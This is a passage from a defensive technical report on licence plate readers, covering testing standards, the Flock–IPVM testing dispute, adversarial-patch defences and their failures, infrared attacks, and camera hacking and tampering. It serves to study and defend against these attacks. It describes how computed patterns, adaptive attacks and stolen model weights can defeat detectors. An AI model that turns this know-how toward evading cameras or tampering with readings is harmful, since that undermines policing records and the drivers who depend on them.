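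The draft's wording on adversarial robustness is weaker, however. Its short passage on measuring this robustness uses "can", which in ISO documents marks only a possibility, rather than "shall", which marks a requirement. The passage describes measuring the error rate under a fixed maximum change to the input, which suits digital tests better than printed patterns. An organisation would have to evaluate manipulation only if it listed it among its risks, so one that listed only rain and poor light could apply the draft without testing any adversarial patterns.

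The British police standards are the only ones in the table written for plate readers. Testers must measure the capture rate on at least 250 consecutive vehicles in each lane, or for at least two hours. The two-hour test can be very weak. If only 40 vehicles pass in that time and the camera captures all of them, the true miss rate could still be about 7%, above the 2% the standard allows. The read-rate test is also lenient, because on 250 readings a camera with a true read rate of 93% would reach the required 95% about one time in ten.

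Agencies must repeat these tests when they reinstall or redeploy a camera or another component, but the schedule does not list software updates as a reason to retest. Cameras that store no pictures need an extra check at least every six months, on a sample of about 50 vehicles. Covert cameras are exempt if a test might reveal them. Under the *National Standards for Compliance and Audit of Law Enforcement ANPR* (2019), each agency also reports every year how many cameras it has and how many it tested. A short manipulation test for each camera model, rather than each camera, would add little to this work, because thousands of cameras run the same software.

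### The dispute over testing Flock's cameras

An outside laboratory has to obtain a camera before it can test it. IPVM, a publication that tests security equipment, says it repeatedly offered to buy Flock Safety's products at full price over two years and that Flock blocked the purchases. IPVM has published tests of plate readers from seven other suppliers, including Motorola, Axis and Genetec.

The dispute became public in March 2024, when the American Civil Liberties Union urged communities to reject surveillance products that outsiders cannot evaluate. A Flock spokesperson then told a Texas newspaper that IPVM tested cameras in an indoor laboratory in Philadelphia. She later withdrew the word "indoor" but still said the testing took place in Philadelphia. IPVM replied that it had never tested there and that it tests plate readers outdoors, in varied light and weather, at different speeds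 and angles.

Flock objected that it sells a citywide system, and that tests of "pixels and camera resolution" miss how its devices, software and shared network work together. It also argued that a controlled test at one point in time does not reflect real conditions. The first point has some merit, because a second camera may correct the first one's error, and a test of one device would not show that. But that is a reason to test the alerts as well as the readings, and does not justify preventing either test. Tests of resistance to manipulation in particular need controlled conditions, because the tester has to know what was on the plate and change one thing at a time. IPVM asked to test the cameras with a police agency or community that used them, and says that Flock did not answer.

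The ACLU's *Communities Should Reject Surveillance Products Whose Makers Won't Allow Them to be Independently Evaluated* explains that a subscription or cloud-based design lets a company decide who may use its equipment. A reviewer can buy a conventional camera from a shop, but needs an account to use a leased camera that works only with the supplier's servers.

There is no public sign that Flock and IPVM have since reached an agreement. Flock has allowed other kinds of outside scrutiny. Flock Safety's *Flock Security Testing 2026* describes a penetration test, in which the security firm Bishop Fox looked for ways to break into Flock's systems. Flock says it has fixed the critical and high-severity findings and that the fixes have been independently verified. Such testing is valuable, but a camera that is secure against hackers can still misread a patterned plate. APH Networks' *Flock's AI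 Cameras May Have Misread Over 70% of License Plates* reports that Flock also cites independent evaluations, which found 96% accuracy in counting vehicles and 92% in classifying them by type. Neither figure measures how often the cameras read a plate's characters correctly.

Customers can test a system more easily than outside reviewers because they already have the cameras. Flock Safety's *A Guide to Benchmarking Fixed LPR Solutions* gives agencies a template for running their own trials in direct sun, at night, and in rain or fog. In the same trial, a police force could drive cars fitted with a ghost plate, a computed surround and a harmless surround past the cameras. Before signing a contract, it should secure the right to run such tests, bring in an outside laboratory and publish the error rates, but not the patterns that caused the errors.

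## Detecting altered images as they arrive

Outside a test, nobody knows in advance which pictures carry a pattern meant to mislead the camera, so the software must either give the right answer despite the pattern or flag the picture for a person to check. Several defences work well against patterns designed without knowledge of them, but most fail against patterns designed to get past them. Comparing several views of the same car costs less and is probably more useful to the police. If altered plates are rare, most of the flags from even a good check will be false alarms.

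Nearly all of this research concerns software that detects people, so it applies to plate readers only by analogy. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares many of the defences in the same digital test, using adaptive attacks. The scores below are average precision, out of 100.

| Defence | No pattern | Patch on the body | Patterned clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 |
| Smoothing sharp detail (LGS) | 95.9 | 24.1 | 3.9 |
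| Capping strong internal signals (FNC) | 96.8 | 53.0 | 6.0 |
| Finding and erasing the patch (SAC) | 96.2 | 57.1 | 0.3 |
| Finding, erasing and refilling the patch (Jedi) | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 |
| Training on altered pictures (PBCAT) | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 |

The researchers developed PBCAT themselves, so they had an interest in the result, but the gap in the last column is too large to dismiss.

### Training the software on altered pictures

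An early attempt at adversarial training with licence plates, *Adversarial sample generation and training using geometric masks*, used 1,057 pictures of single characters from Nepalese plates. The researchers' network read 99.5% of them correctly. They then drew lines or round spots over the characters, enlarging the marks until the network failed. It read 24% of the resulting hard pictures correctly. After they retrained it on an equal mix of plain and randomly marked characters, it read 99.7% of the hard pictures correctly.

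However, the researchers had designed the marks in that set to fool the old network. New marks designed to fool the retrained network still worked on 22% of characters using vertical lines, 56% using horizontal lines and 63% using round spots, compared with about 76% for each shape before retraining. The hard set also came from the same 1,057 pictures used in training, so the 99.7% is weak evidence of how the network would perform on other plates.

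For each person in a training picture, PBCAT picks a random position for a patch, divides the patch into 64 squares and alters the half that most affects the network's error. It also makes a faint change to the whole picture. The faint change was essential, because a network trained on patches alone scored 35.4 against the patch attack, slightly worse than one with no defence. This is probably because training tends to protect only against patches like those the network has seen, as *IPG* (2025) notes.

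The gain also depends on the detector. With one other design, PBCAT raised the score under the patch attack from 2.4 to 56.3, but with another only from 53.9 to 58.0. The only physical evidence is four videos of people in patterned clothes, in which the trained detector found the wearer in most frames. Other researchers had made those clothes without PBCAT in mind, so the videos do not show how well it would work against a physical attack designed to defeat it.

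Training appeals to camera operators because the retrained network runs as fast as before. In this test, it lost less than one point on ordinary pictures.

### Cleaning the picture and capping strong signals

Compressing a picture discards fine detail, which can remove a faint adversarial change. It does much less against a printed pattern, because designers usually make these patterns smooth enough to survive printing and still work at a distance. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compare 11 defences in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* and note that removing noise and rescaling are less effective against patches because patches are not limited to small changes.

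LGS, short for local gradients smoothing, is more selective. It measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ and suppresses the areas where they differ most. In that comparison, LGS raised the average score from 30.7 to 71.6 against patterns made without knowledge of it. An attacker can get round it by also requiring the pattern to be smooth, and in the PBCAT test the defended detector then did worse than an undefended one. The filter could also blur the characters on a plate, because they have sharp edges too.

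Other methods use diffusion models, which generate realistic pictures by gradually removing noise. *DisPatch* (2025) uses one to counter patterns that hide objects from a detector or make it report objects that are not there. Repairing a picture of a street may be harmless, but a model that redraws a damaged plate can produce a clear character that was never on it. Operators should therefore treat a reading from a repaired picture only as a lead, and they need to keep the original.

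Feature norm clipping (FNC) works inside the network. Each layer describes every part of the picture with a list of numbers, and patches tend to produce lists with unusually large values. If *f* is such a list, ‖*f*‖ is its length when treated as an arrow, and *c* is the permitted maximum, the capped version is:

$$f' = f \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert f \rVert}\right)$$

With a cap of 12, a list of length 10 is unchanged and a list of length 40 shrinks to 12. The patch can still influence the answer, but it no longer outweighs the rest of the picture.

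The protection depends heavily on the size of the patch. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the capped detector scored at least 53 against patches of the usual size, compared with 37 for the undefended one. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the patch's edges 1.5 times as long and designed it with knowledge of the cap, evidently because many moderate signals can together have the same effect as a few strong ones.

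### Finding the pattern and covering it

A third group of defences searches for the pattern and removes it before the detector runs. SAC, or "segment and complete", uses a network trained to mark suspicious pixels, then expands the marked area into a complete shape and erases it. Jedi looks for areas with unusually dense, unpredictable detail, erases them and fills the gaps using the surrounding image.

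Zheng and colleagues tested these and other methods on 94 kinds of pattern and 11 detectors. The attackers knew the detectors but not the defences.

| Method | Average score (30.7 with no defence) | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5 | 0.07 s |
| PAD | 76.1 | about 32 s |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 0.46 s |
| LGS | 71.6 | 0.83 s |
| SAC | 60.9 | 0.04 s |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 3.4 s |
| DIFFender (diffusion) | 56.2 | 12.2 s |

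NAPGuard was the best at locating patterns, which matters more to a police force that wants to alert a reviewer. NutNet was the best at restoring the detector's correct output, which is more useful if the force wants the software to find the person despite the pattern.

The physical test used 30 printed patterns and 540 phone photos taken from three to nine metres away. Methods that had done well on digital images generally also worked well on these photos, except PAD, which often misidentified people as patterns and erased them. All the defences did worst when the pattern was within about 30 degrees of facing the camera directly. Roadside cameras usually photograph number plates from such angles, so the result is discouraging for their use.

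Adaptive attacks defeated SAC easily but had little effect on PAD. PAD's resistance has been attributed to its complexity, which makes the gradient hard to calculate, but the 2018 attack on such defences showed that this kind of protection is fragile. Jedi's resistance may be more reliable, because a pattern with less dense detail is harder for Jedi to find but also tends to be a weaker attack.

Training on more varied pictures improves detection. After NAPGuard was retrained on the new collection, its score against two kinds of pattern left out of that collection rose from about 51 to 72. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) identifies the shortage of such collections as a serious limit on new defences. A police force could build one for licence plates by photographing every altered plate it seizes.

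When the pattern lies on the characters, erasing it also erases part of the registration, so the software can only flag the picture. A printed surround is easier to remove because it covers none of the plate. If the detector's rectangle includes the surround, the characters will fill an unusually small part of the rectangle, and the software could crop the picture more tightly. This check would take little computation, but nobody seems to have tested it.

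### One outfit against nine defences

Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest physical evidence against relying on any of these methods. They printed patterns on shirts and trousers and filmed two actors turning in a circle while wearing them. One outfit had a pattern computed against an undefended detector, and another had a pattern computed jointly against that detector and two defended ones, one with adversarial training and the other with capped signals. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the wearer.

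| Defence | Pattern computed against one detector | Pattern computed against three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96% |
| Adversarial training | 5% | 65% |
| IDBD (masks dense, sharp detail) | 25% | 70% |
| LGS | 28% | 83% |
| Jedi | 79% | 88% |
| FNC | 95% | 98% |
| SAC and NAPGuard | 96% | 96% |

The second outfit beat each of the nine defences in the study at least 65% of the time, although its designers used only two of them to compute its pattern. Adversarial training looks nearly sufficient if only the first column is considered. SAC and NAPGuard made no difference, probably because their developers had trained them to find compact patches rather than patterns that cover the whole body.

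The study used just two actors, and its adversarially trained detector had learned only from faint changes to whole pictures. The researchers did not test PBCAT, which some of them had published four months earlier. A better-trained detector might therefore still work. But the results show that a defence needs testing against large patterns as well as small ones, which matters for a wrapped car or a wide plate surround.

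### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no pattern up to a stated size can change the answer for a particular test picture. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) achieves this by covering parts of the picture in turn.

Suppose, for example, that the software decides whether a character is a B or an 8 by adding up the scores of a strip of ten pixels. A positive total means B. In a clean picture of a B, every pixel scores +1, while a covered pixel scores 0. If an attacker controls two neighbouring pixels and makes each score −10, the total falls from 10 to −12 and the software reads the character as an 8.

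The defence has three masks, covering pixels 1–4, 4–7 and 7–10, so at least one of them fully covers a two-pixel pattern wherever it lies. If the pattern is on pixels 1 and 2, the first mask hides it, the total is 6, and the answer is B. The other two masks leave it visible, so the total is −16 and the answer is 8.

A simple vote would choose the wrong answer by two to one. The software instead checks the minority answer by keeping the first mask in place and adding each of the others. The totals are now 3 and 2, so the answer is B every time. Because all the answers agree, the software returns B.

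A wrong minority answer cannot pass this check. If the first mask left the pattern visible, one of the second masks will hide it and produce a B, so the answers will not all agree. When no minority answer passes, the majority answer must be right, because a correct minority answer would have passed.

The proof requires only that the software answer correctly on the clean picture under every pair of masks, which a tester can check in advance. The software meets this condition here because any two masks leave at least two pixels visible. The certificate then covers every pattern up to two pixels wide, in any position, even if the attacker knows the whole defence.

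It does not cover a pattern three pixels wide. On pixels 3–5, such a pattern sticks out from behind every mask, so the software answers 8 all three times and returns 8. The general rule for the width of the masks is:

$$m = p + s - 1$$

Here *m* is the width of a mask, *p* is the widest pattern it must cover, and *s* is the step from one mask to the next. In the example, 4 = 2 + 3 − 1. To cover a three-pixel pattern with masks of the same width, the step must shrink to 2, so four masks are needed instead of three. *PatchCURE* (2023) examines the resulting trade-off between protection, accuracy and computation.

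On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Xiang and colleagues used 36 masks against a square pattern covering 2% of the picture. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was 83.9%, less than a point below the undefended network. The certificate held for 62.1% of the test pictures. The method could not prove the rest safe, although many might have been. With a pattern covering a quarter of the picture, the certified share fell to 20.5%.

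These percentages come from a test set, where the right answers are known. A new picture from the road has no known answer to check against, so the operator cannot tell whether it is among the 62.1%. *MRCert* (2026) is about certifying pictures that already carry a pattern when they arrive, which is closer to what an operator needs.

The method in its present form is poorly suited to licence plates. A mask large enough to hide a pattern the size of one character can also hide a character, and then the software cannot read the full registration, so the condition fails for every plate. Certified masking is better suited to deciding whether a picture contains a vehicle, or to protecting one character against a small spot.

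Police may need only a warning that an image has been altered, not a corrected reading. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that guarantees such a warning, which is easier to certify than a corrected reading. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, an older method of this kind covered 74.3% of ImageNet pictures. However, an attacker can trigger warnings on purpose and overwhelm the people who review them.

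### Infrared patterns that people cannot see

A second kind of picture may reveal tampering that a single picture doesn't show. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) placed a spinning display of infrared lights in front of traffic signs. The signs looked almost normal to a person, but a camera without an infrared filter recorded a bright shape, and in many of the tests the software misread every frame.

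The proposed filter blocks infrared light before it reaches the sensor. In a direct comparison, the software misread every picture taken without the filter and none taken with it. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) warns that such filters make a camera less useful in low light. This would rule out fitting one to a plate reader's existing camera, which depends on its own infrared flash at night. It would be better to add a second camera with the filter and compare the two pictures.

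This comparison might also reveal printed patterns. In the Texas study, the disruption pattern misled the plate reader in daylight but helped it under a flash, so pictures of the same car with and without a flash could give different readings. This would need much the same equipment as finding ghost plates.

Kühr and colleagues also wrote a software detector that needs no extra camera. Their sensor records strong infrared light as magenta, so the program looks for overexposed areas surrounded by more red and blue than green. It caught between 55% and 99% of the altered pictures, depending on the set-up, and raised two false alarms in about 27,000 normal ones.

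That false-alarm rate is impressive, but it would probably be higher on real roads. The normal pictures were successive video frames from a few arranged scenes, which vary far less than a road full of headlights and wet paint. The detector also relies on the colour response of one sensor. A plate reader's flash makes every plate bright in infrared, and a camera that records infrared in black and white produces no magenta for the detector to find. The detector would need a different clue to work with such a camera.

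### Agreement between frames and between models

When a camera takes several pictures of a passing car, the software can compare the readings. The infrared study gives some support for this approach. The researchers drove towards a sign five times and ran seven models on the video. The models misread the sign in 23% to 98% of frames, depending on the run, so every run included some correct readings that conflicted with the wrong ones.

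Flagging every car whose pictures give different readings can produce far too many alerts to review. Suppose a camera takes five pictures of each car and reads 95% of pictures correctly. If errors were independent, about 23% of ordinary cars would have at least one misread picture. Flagging a car only when at least two pictures differ from the most common reading would reduce the share of ordinary cars flagged to about 2.3%. This rule would catch a pattern that produced the same wrong plate in 60% of pictures about 58% of the time.

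A pattern that fools the reader in the same way in every picture produces no disagreement between readings. A camera that takes only one picture cannot make the comparison, although the next camera along the road can supply a second reading.

Running two different models on the same picture catches patterns that fool one model but rarely fool others. At five metres from a stop sign, the infrared display fooled one model in every frame and ten others in fewer than 9% of frames, so almost any of the ten would have exposed the error. At 20 metres, it fooled eight of those ten in every frame, so a second model that works well as a check at one distance can be nearly useless at another.

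In the Nepalese study, EasyOCR, a widely used character reader that the researchers had not attacked, read only 29.2% of the hard pictures correctly. Some of those failures may not have been caused by the marks, since EasyOCR was not built for Nepal's embossed plates. Two wrong readings can still be useful if they differ, because the disagreement flags the image. The danger is that both models will return the same wrong plate, which is what an impersonator who knows about both will aim for.

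The second model should therefore differ from the first in design and training pictures, not just in size. An attacker can compute one pattern against several models at once, as the outfit that beat nine defences shows, so the identity of the second model is worth keeping confidential.

### How many flags would be right

Suppose a detector examines a million pictures, catches 90% of the altered ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. As with watch-list alerts, the share of its flags that are right depends mostly on how rare the real cases are:

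| Altered pictures | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 15 (66,667) | 60,000 | 9,333 | about 87% |
| 1 in 10,000 (100) | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The first row uses the unproven British figure for illegal plates. Computed patterns are surely much rarer, so the second row is a better guide to a detector that looks only for them. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each of the 10,089 flags in that row would need 28 hours to find 90 altered pictures. The same detector would raise about a million flags a day at Britain's rate of 100 million daily reads.

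Here too, reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few altered pictures. At the infrared study's false-alarm rate of two in 27,000, a detector would raise about 74 false flags in a million pictures, and more than half of all its flags would be correct.

Combining checks can also raise the share of flags that are correct. If two checks each had the rates in the example and their errors were unrelated, flagging only the images that both checks flag would leave 81 correct flags and about 100 false ones. About 45% of flags would be correct, up from 0.9%. In practice, dirt or glare may trigger both checks, so the gain will be smaller. Comparing infrared with visible light and comparing successive frames are a sensible pair because they tend to fail for different reasons.

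Average precision can't be used in this calculation because it measures whether the software still finds the person, not how often a defence flags unaltered pictures. A buyer has to ask for that rate separately, measured on their own traffic.

### What can run at the roadside

A small device on a pole has limited computing power and must keep up with traffic. The British standards' four-second limit for alarms rules out the slowest detection methods even on a powerful computer.

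| Place | Suitable checks |
|---|---|
| Roadside device | Retrained network, capped signals, agreement between frames |
| Server, before an alert goes out | Second model, infrared against visible light, fast pattern finders such as NutNet |
| Later review | PAD, diffusion methods, masking with many masks |

The three methods in the first group add little or no computation. Comparing frames involves only a few short strings of characters, and capping signals adds one simple operation to layers the network already runs. Retraining has the best evidence of the three, provided that the manufacturer trains on large patterns as well as small ones and publishes the effect on ordinary reads.

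Running a second model on every picture roughly doubles the computing work. Running it only on readings that match the watch list would take far less computing and would catch many false alerts before officers act. This would miss listed cars whose plates the first model misread as unlisted ones, so the server should also run the second model on a random sample of the other readings.

NutNet took 0.07 seconds per picture on the researchers' own hardware, but it could be much slower on a roadside chip. At the measured speed, about 80 computers running continuously could process Britain's daily reads, while PAD would need about 37,000. Certified masking falls between the two, at 0.08 to 0.67 seconds per picture on a desktop graphics card, but its 36 masks require running the network at least 36 times for each picture.

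The slow methods are still useful for examining stored pictures of one suspicious vehicle, where half a minute per picture hardly matters. The operator could also run them every month on a few thousand pictures that the fast checks had passed, and have a person examine the results, to estimate how many altered plates those checks miss.

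## Guarding the camera, its software and its watch lists

Someone who tampers with the reader itself can affect every car that passes it, even if every plate is genuine and clean. Vandals have attacked Flock cameras in most American states, hackers have copied the contents of one, and dozens more have streamed live video to the open internet. None of these incidents is known to have put a wrong plate number into police records, although some of the weaknesses could allow it.

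| Target of the tampering | Possible effect on police records | Checks most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Lens or bracket | Missing cars or extra misreads at one camera | Reference picture, known test vehicle |
| Software or settings | Some or all cars ignored or misread | Verified start-up, rereading stored pictures |
| Pictures on their way to the server | False or missing journeys | Signed pictures, encrypted links |
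| Watch list | No alert for a wanted car, or a false alert for an innocent driver | Approval records, comparison with the source list |

### Covered, moved and marked lenses

OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) reports that an NPR review of local news found vandalism in at least 36 US states. People had stolen cameras, sawn them down, shot at them and covered them in paint and stickers. Partial damage is harder to notice than complete failure. A camera with paint across one edge of its lens may read one lane normally but miss the next, and the lower total could be mistaken for light traffic.

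A mark on the lens appears in every picture the camera takes. In *Adversarial Camera Stickers* (2019), Juncheng Li, Frank Schmidt and Zico Kolter put a mostly transparent sticker with faint computed dots over a lens, which made a classifier mistake one chosen kind of object for another. In *The Translucent Patch* (2021), Alon Zolfi and colleagues used a lens sticker to hide some stop signs, though fewer than half, from a detector that still found most other objects. Neither team tested a police plate reader, but the experiments suggest that a camera can miss or misread particular things while its overall counts look normal.

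Software can detect that a camera has been moved by comparing its current picture with one taken on installation day, using fixed objects such as kerbs and signposts. Suppose the picture is 1,000 pixels wide and covers 20 degrees. Turning the camera by two degrees would shift everything by about 100 pixels and move the centre of the view by about 70 cm at a distance of 20 metres. Wind might shift the picture by a few pixels, so an alarm set at 25 pixels would detect the turn without being set off by wind. The camera has to save a view of the whole scene every hour or so for this check, because a close-up of a plate doesn't show the fixed objects.

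A faint sticker may be invisible in any one picture, but averaging many pictures can expose it. The cars differ from picture to picture and blur together, while the mark stays in the same place. If a pixel's brightness normally varies by *σ* from one car to the next, the average over *n* cars varies by only:

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If *σ* is 40 levels on the usual 256-level scale, the average over 1,600 cars has a standard deviation of one level. A busy camera can photograph that many cars in a day, and a dot that darkens the picture by five levels would stand out clearly in the average. Shadows also stay in place for a while, so the software should compare the same hour on several days. Dirt and scratches leave fixed marks too, so someone has to inspect the lens before calling a mark deliberate.

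Driving a known test vehicle past the camera checks the lens, the software and the data link together. One failed pass is weak evidence of a problem, because a camera that just meets the British standards fails to log about 7% of vehicles correctly. Three passes are much more informative. If the operator investigates when at least two fail, a camera that just meets the standards will trigger an investigation about 1.4% of the time, and a camera that fails on 80% of cars will trigger one about 90% of the time. Putting the test vehicle's plate on the watch list also tests whether the system raises an alert.

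A test car is a poor way to detect selective tampering, however. If someone has altered the software to ignore one registration, the camera will pass a test with any other car. To find such a change, the operator can run a sample of the camera's stored pictures through a clean copy of the software on another computer and compare the results. This works only if the altered software saved pictures of the ignored car.

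### The 2025 findings and Flock's replies

The security researcher Jon Gaines took apart Flock devices and published his findings in November 2025. In *Examining the Security Posture of an Anti-Crime Ecosystem*, he reports 45 vulnerabilities, 22 of which had received numbers in the public catalogue of known security flaws. Some accounts give a total of 51, possibly because they cover a different version of the work. The weaknesses include poor authentication, poor use of cryptography, components too old for normal support, and hardware or start-up settings that leave a device open to changes.

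The most serious threat to a camera's readings is an attacker gaining root access, which means full control of the device. According to *Why just destroy them* (Constantin, 2026), Gaines documented flaws in a Flock plate reader that could give an attacker this access. The attacker could then in principle discard pictures of one car, replace pictures before the camera sends them, or change the confidence threshold so that the detector misses more vehicles. This is an inference from what root access permits, and Gaines is not reported to have done any of it to a working police camera.

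Flock had first responded in May 2025, when it called the flaws known publicly at the time "low-severity". Flock Safety's *Gunshot Detection and License Plate Reader Security Alert* (2025) said the company had not "determined a need to remediate devices currently deployed". The company promised to address the problems through remote updates and better factory settings for new devices. After the November paper, Flock Safety (2025) said none of the vulnerabilities affected customers' ability to do their public safety work. It argued that exploiting them required both physical access to a device and "intimate knowledge" of its internal hardware.

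The dispute is partly about how much protection the need for physical access and specialist knowledge provides. Physical access is a weaker barrier for these cameras than for a server in a locked building, because they hang beside public roads and people have repeatedly stolen them. The need for specialist knowledge is also less of an obstacle once researchers or hackers publish their methods. Flock's blanket statement is easiest to accept for faults in hardware connections. Weak authentication can sometimes be exploited over a network, so a police force should ask Flock what access each finding requires.

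Flock's argument about scale is stronger. An attacker who has to climb a pole for every camera can't quietly alter thousands of them, unless the knowledge or keys taken from one also give access to others. But a criminal who wants to pass one junction unrecorded may need to alter only one camera. Tampering may go unnoticed for months if the camera is left in place, whereas a theft is obvious.

The 2026 penetration test by Bishop Fox is more complete because the testers had access to Flock's source code as well as its devices. Flock Safety reports 36 issues, of which it had fixed 24 by September, including two critical ones and seven rated high. The figures in its announcement are slightly inconsistent, since the four severity groups contain 28 issues rather than 36, and the fixed issues in those groups total 25 rather than 24. Minor findings outside the groups might explain the first gap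 but not the second. Customers can download the full report and should check it before relying on the summary.

One medium-severity issue remains because Flock decided not to replace its first-generation camera hardware, which runs Android 8.1, an operating system from 2017. The company says its engineers know this version well and will keep adding security patches themselves. That may work, but customers depend on Flock alone to notice each relevant flaw, adapt the patch and install it.

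### What verified start-up can detect

Flock also added verified start-up, which it calls Secure Boot, to its older plate readers. When the camera turns on, a small piece of trusted code checks the digital signature on the next piece of software before handing over control, and each piece then checks the one after it. If somebody has changed a program in the chain, its signature no longer matches and the camera should refuse to run it. A failed check is a strong sign of corruption or tampering, so the camera should report it and not just restart.

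The check runs at start-up, so it may miss a change someone makes while the camera is running. It also accepts genuine software that contains a flaw. Flock says the check covers the system partitions, the sections of storage that hold the operating software. If a camera keeps its confidence threshold, clock or location somewhere else, someone could change them without invalidating a signature. The server should therefore compare each camera's settings with an approved copy every day.

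### What hackers found in a stolen camera

In September 2026 a group called stegan0gram pulled down a Flock camera from above a road. Cox (2026), in *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software*, reports that the group copied nearly all the data inside and shared the files with 404 Media and WIRED. The group also said it was publishing details of its method so that others could repeat it.

The camera was an Android device with a processor like those in mid-range phones, and it ran about 20 of Flock's own apps, according to Constantin. The hackers found several sections of storage unencrypted, although Flock had said that encryption on the device protected its cameras. One of these sections held a key that opened another section containing pictures and video. Much of the most sensitive storage stayed encrypted.

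TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026) describes silent clips of one or two seconds each. Logs covering about 21 days showed that the camera had taken roughly 1.6 million images of 50,200 vehicles. It took about 28 images of a typical vehicle and more than 100 of some. The camera picked out and cropped the useful images and sent them over a mobile connection to Flock's servers, which apparently read the characters.

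The files also contradict Flock's earlier assurance that physical access would not expose footage because images stayed on a camera only briefly after upload. In response to the September reports, Flock said that removing its cameras was illegal, that nobody had reported the flaw through its official channel, and that it lacked enough detail to assess the claims. Six days later it announced the results of the Bishop Fox test, including verified start-up. Whether the stolen camera already had that protection is unclear. Even if it did, checking the software at start-up does not protect stored pictures when the key to them is in readable storage.

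The logs contained more than 27,000 errors from attempts to save full-resolution images when the storage was full, along with tens of thousands of related errors, crashes and restarts. This detail is especially useful to auditors because someone who found gaps in this camera's pictures might have suspected deletion, even though an ordinary fault had been causing it to lose pictures without any interference.

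### Whether the files include model weights

The public evidence does not show whether the release included the weights of Flock's recognition models. TechSpot's report does not mention them. The camera's software detected people and plates, so the camera probably stored the weights for those tasks in some form, but they may have been in a section the hackers could not decrypt. Tests on the recovered clips found people in 11 of them. If the testers used the camera's own detector, they must have had its weights, but TechSpot does not identify their software.

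An attacker with the detector's weights could mount a white-box attack on it, rather than rely on an attack transferring from another model. This would mainly help with disruption, and the pattern would still have to hide the plate in all of the 28 or so images the camera takes of each car. If the character reader runs only on Flock's servers, a stolen camera would not contain the reader's weights, so impersonation would still depend on transfer or on some way of querying the servers.

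Operators would be wise to assume that outsiders already know the detector's weights. Bill Swearingen, whose pattern covered the wrapped Toyota, had reportedly examined a detector file from Flock's cameras before this release. Flock could retrain the detector, but patterns tend to transfer between closely related models, so a new version would need its own white-box testing.

### Open video feeds and replaced pictures

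404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* describes at least 60 of Flock's Condor cameras that streamed live video to the internet without a login. Condor cameras turn and zoom to follow people, and are not designed to read plates. A reporter stood at a junction in Bakersfield, California, and watched himself on his phone. Schneier (2026), in *Flock Exposes Its AI-Enabled Surveillance Cameras*, quotes the investigation's account of a camera that zoomed in on a man on rollerblades and followed him, minutes before he appeared on a second exposed camera.

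ThreatCluster's *Wflx Flock Safety Exposes Live Police Camera Feeds in Data Breach*, a machine-written summary of local television news, reports that Flock blamed the exposure on a configuration error and denied that it pointed to a broader security problem. The summary also reports that outsiders could "manipulate" the feeds. If that means steering the cameras, somebody could have turned one away from a scene, but a single word in an automatic summary is weak evidence. Even just watching a live feed would help an attacker, because it shows the camera's blind spots, and automatic zooming shows whether the camera has detected someone.

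Encryption would not have prevented this. It stops anyone between the camera and the server from reading or changing the data, but a server with no login will send its encrypted video to anyone who connects. The camera and the server need to verify each other's identity before they exchange anything. The server should log every failed attempt, since repeated failures from one camera may mean that another device is impersonating it. A monthly search from outside the network for cameras that require no login would find open feeds like these.

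Signed pictures protect against replacement after the camera has taken them. The camera first computes a short fingerprint of the picture and its details:

$$h = H(\text{picture},\ \text{time},\ \text{camera},\ \text{serial number})$$

The hash function *H* turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, *h*, that changes completely if even one pixel changes. The camera signs *h* with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but making a new one requires the secret key. If someone later replaces the picture with one of a different car, the fingerprint changes and the check fails.

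The serial number lets the server detect missing and repeated pictures. If the server receives pictures 4,101, 4,102 and 4,105, two are missing. An attacker who resends yesterday's picture will repeat an old number, even though the picture's signature is valid. The stolen camera's storage errors show that missing numbers will often have innocent causes, so the camera should also send a signed note whenever it fails to save a picture.

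A signature cannot show that a picture is true, because a camera will also sign an image of a cloned plate or of a view through a painted lens. If someone controls the software that runs before the signing step, the camera may sign a picture that its sensor never took. The false face videos in the Chinese tax fraud entered at that point. Each camera also needs its own protected chip for the key, because a thief could use a key left in ordinary storage to sign false pictures in the camera's name. Cropping a picture invalidates its signature, so a camera that uploads cropped pictures has to sign the cropped version or keep the signed original.

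### Has tampering changed police readings?

Police have certainly lost some readings to vandalism, since a stolen or painted camera cannot record passing plates. The evidence shows only that subtler kinds of tampering are possible. Gaines found weaknesses that could give someone control of a device, and stegan0gram copied a camera's files, but neither is reported to have altered a reading that police then used. *Hackers took home a stolen Flock camera. What they found was massive* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a former Secret Service cybercrime expert who said the theft did not appear to have compromised Flock's wider cloud network.

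The lack of a documented case is only mildly reassuring, because a police force without signed pictures or settings checks would probably record a planted reading as a normal one, and a car that the camera had been made to ignore would leave no record. Flock says the weaknesses found in the Bishop Fox test did not lead to outsiders accessing customer data or systems, but that statement is about the test and cannot establish what happened to every roadside camera.

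### Access logs and watch lists

Access logs reveal misuse only if someone reviews them. Fortune (2026) reports the arrest of a Florida officer over more than 700 unauthorised searches for his estranged wife's vehicle between September 2024 and June 2026, about one a day. The searches did not alter any readings, but an employee who can make them unnoticed for almost two years might also be able to change a watch list unnoticed. A weekly count of how often each user searched for each plate would have ranked this case near the top.

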